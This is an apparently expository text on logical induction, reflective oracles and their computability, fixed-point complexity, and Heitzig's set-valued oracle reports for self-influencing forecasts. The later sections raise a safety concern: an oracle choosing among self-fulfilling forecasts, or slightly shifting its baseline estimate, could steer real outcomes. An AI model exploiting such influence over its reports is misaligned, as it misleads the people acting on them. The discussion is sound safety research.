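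Calibration is harder here than for the reflective predictor, which receives each bit before it forecasts the next. A logical inductor may have to assign probabilities to many sentences before it gets feedback on whether any of them is true. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. Each group has its own distant digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. If nobody can predict the digits, 1/2 is a sensible probability for each sentence. But the share of sentences that are true may not settle near 1/2. If the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and a false group of 10,000 would then bring that share below 10%.

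For sequences like this, the theorem guarantees only that the frequency of truth infinitely often comes arbitrarily close to the range of probabilities the reasoner assigned. If the reasoner can find out whether each selected sentence is true before it has to assign a probability to the next, the average error converges to 0.

Self-knowledge is a finite version of the reflection principle. Take any sequence of sentences φₙ that a fast program can list, and any fixed a and b. Let ψₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between a and b". On day n, ψₙ's price is above 1 − εₙ if φₙ's price is between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, and below εₙ if φₙ's price is below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ. We can choose margins δₙ that approach 0, and the errors εₙ then also approach 0. There is no guarantee about ψₙ's price when φₙ's price is within δₙ of a or b.

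### Soft thresholds and the liar-like sentence

Without continuity, the market maker's search could fail. For example, a trader might buy one share of φ at any price below 0.6 and sell one at any other price. It earns more than 0.4 if it buys and φ is true, and at least 0.6 if it sells and φ is false. So at every price, one of the two outcomes gives the trader a profit above the limit.

A soft threshold avoids this. Suppose the trader buys one share at prices up to 0.59, sells one at prices from 0.61, and changes the amount linearly in between, so that it does not trade at 0.6. The trader can make its threshold steeper each day, but on any one day a small enough change in price has almost no effect on its trade. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as access to the prices with only finite precision.

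The market now gives a liar-like sentence a stable price. Let χₙ be equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8". If the price on day n were below 0.79 infinitely often, χₙ would be true on those days, and a trader with a soft threshold could buy it and earn more than 20 cents a share. If it were above 0.81 infinitely often, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could profit by selling it. The same argument works for any margin, so the price of χₙ on day n converges to 0.8.

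Whether χₙ is true depends on differences too small for the traders to use. If the frequency of truth converges, the price is below 0.8 on about 80% of days and at or above it on the rest. A trader with a sharp threshold at 0.8 would be right every day, earning about 20 cents on each true sentence and 80 cents on each false one, or 32 cents a day on average. An exact comparison with 1/2 had the same advantage on the adversarial sequence for the reflective predictor.

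The paradox disappears after day n, because anyone can then compute day n's price and check whether it was below 0.8. The price of χₙ therefore later converges to 0 or 1.

Self-trust also depends on soft thresholds. Roughly, a logical inductor's probability for φ, given that it will later assign φ a probability above p, is at least p. This fails if the threshold is sharp. Suppose φ is equivalent to "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". Given that the later probability will be at least 0.5, φ is false, so the reasoner should give it a probability near 0, not 0.5. Given only that the later probability will be very close to 0.5, the reasoner gives φ a probability of about 0.5. A logical inductor can therefore trust its later judgment in general and still expect to be wrong about a paradoxical sentence.

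### No computable rate of convergence

No program can compute, for every sentence and every k, a day after which the sentence's probability stays within 2^−k of its limit. Such a program could be used to compute P∞, which is not computable by the earlier proof because it is coherent and gives the theorems of Peano arithmetic probability 1. The same argument applies to any computable sequence of beliefs that converges to a coherent assignment for Peano arithmetic, not only to logical inductors.

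Garrabrant and colleagues rule out even a bound that covers only theorems. Their proof uses the fact that P∞(φ) is below 1 unless φ is a theorem, and above 0 unless φ is refutable. It is above 0 because a trader can buy one share of φ when its price falls to 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8 and so on, spending at most $1 in total. If the deductive process never refutes φ, there is always a consistent truth assignment under which every share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit a market where φ's price fell to 0.

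Suppose a program could compute, for each ε, a day after which a theorem's price must stay above 1 − ε. To determine whether φ is a theorem, one could search in parallel for a proof of φ and for an ε and a day past its bound when φ's price was at most 1 − ε. Exactly one search would succeed. Running this procedure on sentences of the form "program i halts" would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

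A similar pair of searches shows that every name of P∞ solves the halting problem. Given a name of P∞, we search for a proof that program i halts and, at the same time, for an approximation showing that P∞("program i halts") is below 1. Exactly one search succeeds. A halting oracle can also compute P∞, because P∞ is limit-computable. We infer that P∞ is not low, although some coherent reflective assignments are. The extra power comes from the requirement that only theorems have a limiting price of 1.

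P∞ also outperforms the universal mixture M from Solomonoff induction. If we add new symbols b₁, b₂, … to the language to represent bits, P∞ gives a probability to every possible bit string, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it dominates M. M doesn't dominate P∞, because P∞ gives positive probability to the hypothesis that the bits encode a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, while M gives it probability 0. If M gave it positive probability, a program using coin flips could produce such a theory with positive probability, which is impossible.

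### Objections

The program is extremely slow. With 100 sentences, it may have to check up to about 10^30 truth assignments for every set of prices it considers. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it is impractical, and compare it to Solomonoff induction, which is not computable but resembles practical methods that combine the advice of many experts. A stricter time limit for the traders would make the program faster but let it overlook more patterns. The tradeoff between a logical inductor's running time and its speed of convergence is an open question.

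A more serious objection is that the theorems guarantee nothing by any particular day. The best reply is that, according to some of them, a logical inductor eventually anticipates proofs, even when finding them takes longer by any computable margin. A program that gave every sentence a price of 0 until it found a proof would also be right about every theorem in the limit, but it would never anticipate one. However, there is no computable bound on how long "eventually" takes, so an observer cannot tell whether the prices for a given pattern of sentences have become reliable.

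Some properties one might want fail even in the limit, such as becoming certain of a true universal statement after checking more and more of its cases. For any computable function f, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to "Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. But its probability for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below 1 in the limit, because Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that sentence.

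Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable sequence of beliefs can converge to beliefs that are both coherent and certain of every true statement that a computable property holds for all numbers. We can prove this by adapting the earlier proof to programs with a halting oracle. If such a limit P existed, the extraction procedure would produce a complete consistent theory containing all these true statements, including every true statement that a program never halts. Together with Peano arithmetic, these statements prove the output of any halting program that uses a halting oracle. Since P would be limit-computable, a program with a halting oracle could extract the theory and guess all these outputs correctly. But another such program could output the opposite of the guess about itself, which contradicts the guesses all being correct.

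The last objection is that logical induction has no account of action. It does not specify which sentences to think about or what to do with the resulting beliefs. An agent could add a decision rule that compares actions by expected value. On day n, the expected value of a quantity X between 0 and 1 is the average of the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". This average is a fraction, so the agent can compare its actions exactly, but the comparison is only as accurate as that day's prices.

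Actions that the agent rejects also pose a difficulty. If the agent is a program that always chooses A over B, the probability it assigns to "the agent chooses B on day n" approaches 0. The expected value of choosing B is then a ratio of two numbers near 0. As with robust division, tiny errors can turn this ratio into any number between 0 and 1, so the agent may never discover that B is better.

Garrabrant and colleagues regard logical induction as a first step toward a theory of rational agents that reason about themselves with limited powers of deduction, and they do not claim that it solves such problems. They suggest using logical inductors in game theory and economics, in place of models in which agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

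## Two weaker oracles that can be computed

A logical inductor is computable partly because it deals with only finitely many sentences and traders each day. Similarly, a reflective oracle is computable if it only has to be right about machines that finish within a fixed time. Another option is for the oracle to return a less precise answer, such as a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

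### A time limit for the machines

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* starts with an obvious proposal that fails. Suppose the oracle must be right about every machine that halts in time polynomial in its input, a number n. For any ordinary program A, let E be a machine that takes n and simulates A for n steps. If A has halted, E returns A's output. Otherwise, E queries the oracle for E's own output on 2^n and returns the answer.

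Writing 2^n in binary takes only about n steps, so E respects the limit. But starting from n = 4, the next inputs are 16, 65,536 and a number with 19,729 digits. If A ever halts, E detects this at some input in the chain, and the correct output passes back to the first input. The oracle would then be a consistent guesser, which no program can compute.

Giving all machines in a chain the same limit C fixes this. The oracle must answer correctly about every machine that always halts within C steps, writes no query longer than C symbols, and queries the oracle only about machines that also meet these conditions. It may give any answer about other machines.

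Such an oracle is still powerful. A program with 100 bits of memory can pass through about 10^30 states before it halts. A machine with the oracle can simulate a few steps of this program, then query the oracle about a machine that continues from the resulting state. That machine does the same, so each machine in the chain runs only briefly. The post concludes that an oracle with a limit proportional to f(n) lets a machine solve, in time proportional to f(n), any problem that needs f(n) memory.

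A second theorem covers nondeterministic computation, where a program may guess a solution and then check it. If the possible solutions are 20-bit strings, a machine can toss 20 coins and check the resulting string. It succeeds with probability at least 2^−20 if a solution exists and with probability 0 otherwise, so one query with the threshold 2^−21 distinguishes the two cases.

Readers of the post said that the proof about memory was unclear and that the argument for the oracles' existence was not rigorous. They also asked for formal definitions and an upper bound on the oracles' power. We can complete the proof about memory by working backwards from the last machine in the chain. There is a last machine because a program that halts never repeats a state. This machine outputs the result without querying the oracle. The oracle must be right about this machine, so the machine before it outputs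 the same result, and so on back to the first.

### Why the limited oracle is computable

For a fixed C, only finitely many queries matter. Let v₁, …, v_N be the probabilities that the oracle answers 1 to each of them. A machine that always halts within C steps has finitely many possible runs, and the probability of each run is a product of factors 1/2, vⱼ and 1 − vⱼ. The probability that the machine in query i outputs 1 is therefore a polynomial Pᵢ(v) with rational coefficients. If pᵢ is the threshold in query i, the oracle is accurate when, for every i,

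- vᵢ = 1 if Pᵢ(v) > pᵢ, and
- vᵢ = 0 if Pᵢ(v) < pᵢ.

The finite game of Fallenstein and colleagues shows that these conditions have a solution. Schaefer and Štefankovič report in *Fixed Points, Nash Equilibria, and the Existential Theory of the Reals* that a method Alfred Tarski published in 1948 determines whether polynomial conditions like these have a real solution. A program can use this method to test whether some solution has v₁ ≤ 1/2, keep a half of the interval that contains a solution, and repeat this for every coordinate until it reaches any desired accuracy. We conclude that a single program computes an accurate oracle for every C.

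The probabilities of the oracle's answers may be irrational. Suppose a machine asks the oracle twice whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and outputs 1 unless both answers are 1. If v is the probability that the oracle answers 1, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − v². Only a tie is consistent, as with the contrarian machine, so this probability must be exactly 1/2, which gives v = 1/√2. There is always a solution in algebraic numbers, as with Nash equilibria.

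Schaefer and Štefankovič also cite John Canny's 1988 proof that polynomial memory is enough to decide such conditions. The number of queries and runs grows exponentially with C, so we infer that memory exponential in C is enough to compute the oracle, which gives a crude version of the requested upper bound.

The oracle is therefore non-computable only when no single limit C covers all the queries. A program can compute an oracle for each C in turn, but the answers about a given machine may keep changing as C grows. If they converged with a known error bound, the values they converged to would be computable. Those values would also be right about every program that halts, since each such program falls within the limit once C is large enough. They would then give a computable consistent guesser, which is impossible.

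The oracle is not guaranteed to be accurate about machines that run for more than C steps. These always include some machines that compute the oracle themselves. Let D be a program that computes the oracle's answer about D to within 1/4, without querying the oracle, and then does the opposite. If D halted within C steps, the oracle would have to be right about it, which is impossible. So D takes more than C steps, and the guarantee may not cover an agent whose running time includes computing its oracle.

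### How long it takes to find a fixed point

Finding consistent answers can take a very long time even for a small system. In *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) distinguish two kinds of approximation to a fixed point. A weak approximation is a point that the function moves by less than ε, and a strong approximation is a point within ε of a true fixed point.

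Finding a weak approximation is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, meaning that it is in the class and is as hard as any problem in it. A typical PPAD problem gives programs that compute the next and previous points on an enormous set of paths. It also gives one end of a path, and the task is to find another end. Following the path always works but may take exponentially many steps. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) uses an equivalent definition, in which the task is to find an exact fixed point of a map made of linear pieces.

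*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves PPAD-hardness for forecasts that influence what they predict. One of its proofs starts from a two-dimensional problem that Chen and Deng showed in 2009 to be PPAD-complete. A program colors the points of a triangular grid with three colors, and the task is to find a small triangle whose corners have all three colors. In one dimension, repeated halving quickly finds an approximate fixed point, so the difficulty increases between one and two dimensions, as it does for computability.

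Strong approximation appears to be harder still. Etessami and Yannakakis consider three-player games with a single Nash equilibrium, in which one player uses a certain action with probability either 0 or almost 1. Deciding which of these two probabilities is correct is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k for given whole numbers. Whether this problem is in NP had been open since the 1970s. The best general upper bound they know for strong approximation is polynomial memory. They also show that a strategy profile can be an ε-equilibrium for a doubly exponentially small ε and still be almost as far as possible from the game's only equilibrium.

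A limited oracle can avoid the harder problem if it may answer either way when a machine's probability is within δ of the threshold. Let the target for vᵢ be 1/2 + (Pᵢ(v) − pᵢ)/(2δ), cut off at 0 and 1. The targets depend continuously on v, so a program can find rational answers that all lie within 0.01 of their targets. If a machine's probability under these answers is more than δ above the threshold, the oracle answers 1 with probability at least 0.99. We infer that a weak approximation is enough, even if an exactly consistent oracle would give very different answers, because the machines consult these same approximate answers.

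### Logical induction with a limited oracle

*Oracle Induction Proofs* analyzes a version of logical induction that uses a time-limited oracle. The market is a machine that queries the oracle about itself, instead of searching for prices as the market maker in logical induction does. On each day t, the machine outputs a random string of bits representing a possible world. The market's probability for a statement is the probability that this string satisfies the statement.

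With probability 2^−(t+3), the market outputs a uniformly random string. Otherwise it draws a trader and a budget at random and runs the trader to get a statement about the bits. It then samples a string from its own distribution conditional on that statement, using binary search with the oracle to find the probabilities it needs. The oracle also checks whether the trader might have exceeded its budget in any possible world, much as it detects whether any 20-bit string is a solution.

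A trader stakes $1 a day on a statement. If the statement is true, the trader receives $1 divided by the market's probability for it, as if it had bought shares at that price. Suppose on day 1, traders with 70% of the total weight choose φ, and the rest choose "not φ". The uniform part has weight 1/16 and gives φ a probability of 1/2, so the market's probability for φ is (15/16) × 0.7 + 1/32, or about 0.69. If φ is true, its supporters receive about $1.45 each, but all the traders together receive only about $1.02 per dollar staked.

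The combined trader can never do much better, because the market consists almost entirely of the traders' own distributions. Ignoring approximation errors, its return on day t is at most 1/(1 − 2^−(t+3)) per dollar, so its total profit over all days stays below 14 cents. *Oracle Induction Proofs* shows that the combined trader still can't exploit the market when those errors are included. As with the original algorithm, this implies that no single trader within the time limit can exploit the market either.

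Each day requires only a finite limit, which grows polynomially with the traders' running time and the length of the strings. We infer that the construction is computable if each day's oracle keeps the answers from earlier days. The extension theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues allows this. But nobody has proved that the market has every property of a logical inductor, and the betting game doesn't reward traders for reporting their true beliefs.

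### A report with nothing left to choose

A time limit doesn't remove the problem of several consistent answers. If people act on a forecast, an oracle that chooses among several self-fulfilling forecasts influences which future occurs. This is true even of oracles that only answer questions, which some AI safety researchers propose building because a system without goals of its own seems less dangerous than one that acts.

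*Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) studies the theorem that an order-preserving map has a smallest fixed point, which singles out one solution. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) uses this theorem to define an oracle that reports a set of probabilities.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and both the founder and the investors react to the answer. If the oracle announces p, the probability of success becomes

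g(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

The forecasts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are each accurate if announced. Suppose the oracle's score is 1 − (x − p)², where p is the announced forecast and x is 1 if the startup succeeds and 0 if it fails. This rule rewards honesty when forecasts don't influence the outcome. Here the expected score is 0.91 for announcing 0.1 or 0.9, but only 0.84 for 0.8, because more predictable outcomes give higher expected scores. Announcing 0 gives an even higher expected score of 0.95, because the startup then succeeds with probability 0.05. Announcing 1 gives the same score.

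Neither of these best reports comes true. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) finds that, under reasonable assumptions about how the world responds, optimal reports are almost never fixed points. In a discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, one participant suggests that a unique fixed point is probably safer than several, because self-fulfilling prophecies are then less of a concern.

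Heitzig's oracle reports a set C of probabilities instead. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces C, so that f({p}) = g(p). The baseline f(∅) is the probability if the oracle declines to answer. Requiring only that f(C) belong to C does not determine a smallest set, because {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this condition but have no member in common.

Heitzig therefore lifts f to a map F from sets to sets, where F(C) consists of the values f(C′) for all subsets C′ of C, including the empty set. The oracle must report a set C with F(C) = C. If a reader narrows this answer to any subset of C and acts on it, the resulting probability is still in C, and every value in C results from some choice of subset.

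If C grows, it has more subsets, so F(C) can only grow. The Knaster–Tarski theorem shows that such a map has a smallest fixed point. Let L be the intersection of all sets C with F(C) ⊆ C.

1. L is contained in each of these sets, so F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C for each of them. Therefore F(L) ⊆ L.
2. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is itself one of these sets. Therefore L ⊆ F(L), and L = F(L).

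Every other fixed point is one of the sets in the intersection, so it contains L. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this proof doesn't require continuity. The oracle reports L, which depends only on how the world responds.

### Computing the report from below

One can approach L by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first step gives the baseline a, the second gives a and g(a), and every later step gives a finite set. The union of all these sets may omit the value they converge to, so Heitzig works with closed sets. If f is continuous, the closure of the union is the smallest closed fixed point.

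The result can still be awkward. Heitzig supposes that ambiguity unsettles the founder, so a wide answer pulls the probability towards the baseline of 0.4. The smallest fixed point is then the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered isolated points up to 0.40.

Requiring the answer to be an interval fills such gaps. Suppose g is continuous and never decreases, and the response to a set always lies within the range of responses to its members. Heitzig proves that the smallest interval then runs from the baseline a to the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. If the founder in the example meets these conditions and the baseline is 0.4, the answer is [0.1, 0.4].

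The oracle can round outwards to two decimal places to make the computation stop. The upper end stays at 0.40, and the lower end moves as follows.

| Lower end | Response g | Rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.308 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.221 | 0.22 |
| 0.22 | 0.165 | 0.16 |
| 0.16 | 0.131 | 0.13 |
| 0.13 | 0.115 | 0.11 |
| 0.11 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

A program that can only approximate g can't confirm that g(0.10) is exactly 0.10, so it may round down to 0.09. Since g(0.09) is about 0.095, it stops there and reports [0.09, 0.40].

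This works in general under the same conditions. At each step, the program approximates the responses, rounds them outwards by at most 0.02, and adds the result to its interval. The ends of the interval only move outwards, along a finite grid, so the program stops. When it stops, all responses to parts of the interval lie inside it, so the interval contains the exact answer by the first part of the Knaster–Tarski proof. Each end is within 0.02 of some actual response, so announcing the interval reproduces it to within 0.02.

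To handle d probabilities at once, Heitzig uses convex sets in the cube [0,1]^d. Rounding a convex set outwards means replacing it with the smallest set that contains it from a finite family, so the family must have such a smallest set for every convex set. Polytopes with corners on a grid don't have this property, because two of them can overlap in a polytope with corners off the grid. Heitzig instead fixes a finite list of directions for the faces and lets each face move in steps of fixed size. With a precision parameter k, rounding moves a convex set by at most 3d/k, and the iteration stops after at most ((2k + 1)^d − 1)·2dk² + 1 steps. For two probabilities and an accuracy of 0.1, k is 60 and the bound is about 211 million steps. Each step must also process every part of the current answer, which can take a lot of computation.

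### What the rounded answer leaves open

Reporting a set removes the choice that caused the safety worry and also helps with computability. A program can find an interval that contains a fixed point of a plateau map whatever the sign of the parameter a, although no program can find an exact fixed point of every such map. With a baseline of 1/2 and a = 0, the program above may report about [0.32, 0.68], which contains the exact answer for every a close enough to 0.

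But that exact answer jumps at a = 0, from about [1/3, 1/2] when a is slightly negative, to the single point 1/2 when a = 0, to about [1/2, 2/3] when a is slightly positive. So no program can compute it uniformly, and the rounded interval may be much wider than the exact one. Heitzig's theorem guarantees that the computed answer contains the exact answer and nearly reproduces itself, but it doesn't limit the distance between them.

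Insisting on the smallest fixed point can even make a one-dimensional problem harder. Let s₁, s₂, … be the computable increasing sequence that converges to Specker's non-computable number s, and define

g(x) = x + Σ 2^−n · max(0, sₙ − x), summing over n = 1, 2, 3, …

This g is computable, never decreases, and maps [0,1] to itself. It raises every x below s and leaves all other points fixed. Starting from a baseline of 0, the iteration converges to s, so the exact answer is the interval [0, s]. No program can compute the upper end of this interval. The canonical answer may therefore be non-computable even though g has many computable fixed points, such as 1.

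Etessami and colleagues found a similar contrast in running time. For an order-preserving map on a grid, finding some fixed point is a PPAD problem, but finding the smallest is NP-hard even in one dimension. Their proof numbers the true/false assignments to n variables from 0 to 2^n − 1. The map leaves x fixed if assignment x satisfies a given formula, and otherwise moves x to x + 1. The last point, 2^n, is always fixed, and it is the smallest fixed point exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. In high dimensions, finding even one fixed point of an order-preserving map may be infeasible, since *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) links a fast algorithm to the failure of cryptographic assumptions.

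The safety benefit also depends on how well the oracle predicts responses to its reports. In the startup example, a baseline of 0.81 leads to the answer [0.81, 0.9], but a baseline of 0.79 leads to [0.1, 0.79]. A system that could shift its baseline estimate by 0.02 would regain much of the influence that the rule was supposed to remove. Heitzig proposes training the predictor only for accuracy and using a separate search to select the report. However, only the announced report produces an outcome to learn from, and it is an open question how to estimate the responses to all the others.

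### Deciding with a wide interval

A wide interval matters only if it contains the point where the best decision changes. Suppose an investment costs 0.3 and returns 1 if the startup succeeds, so it is worthwhile when the probability of success is above 0.3. If the interval is [0.05, 0.25], declining is best. If it is [0.1, 0.4], investing could lose 0.2 or gain 0.1 on average, so an investor who declines gives up at most 0.1. In general, if one action is better above a threshold c and the gain or loss equals the distance from c, the safer action loses at most half the interval's width compared with the best action. With [0.1, 0.9], that loss can reach 0.4, and the interval gives no probabilities for calculating an average.

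Heitzig suggests using these intervals in safety checks, which could deploy a system, abstain or defer the decision. For example, a check might allow an action if the whole interval for the probability of harm is below 0.05, forbid it if the whole interval is above 0.05, and otherwise refer it to a person. Wide intervals then lead to caution, but if they are common, the check will refer most decisions.

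The reader also makes part of the oracle's choice. Someone who receives [0.1, 0.4] and acts on the midpoint, 0.25, brings about a probability of g(0.25), or about 0.18. Acting on 0.4 would make it about 0.31. Heitzig also defines a wider report that includes the baseline and every self-fulfilling forecast, which in the startup example is [0.1, 0.9]. A founder who treats this as either 0.1 or 0.9 makes that the true probability. The endpoints alone don't show this, because the same interval could describe a startup whose chances depend on facts nobody knows and not on how the founder reads the report.
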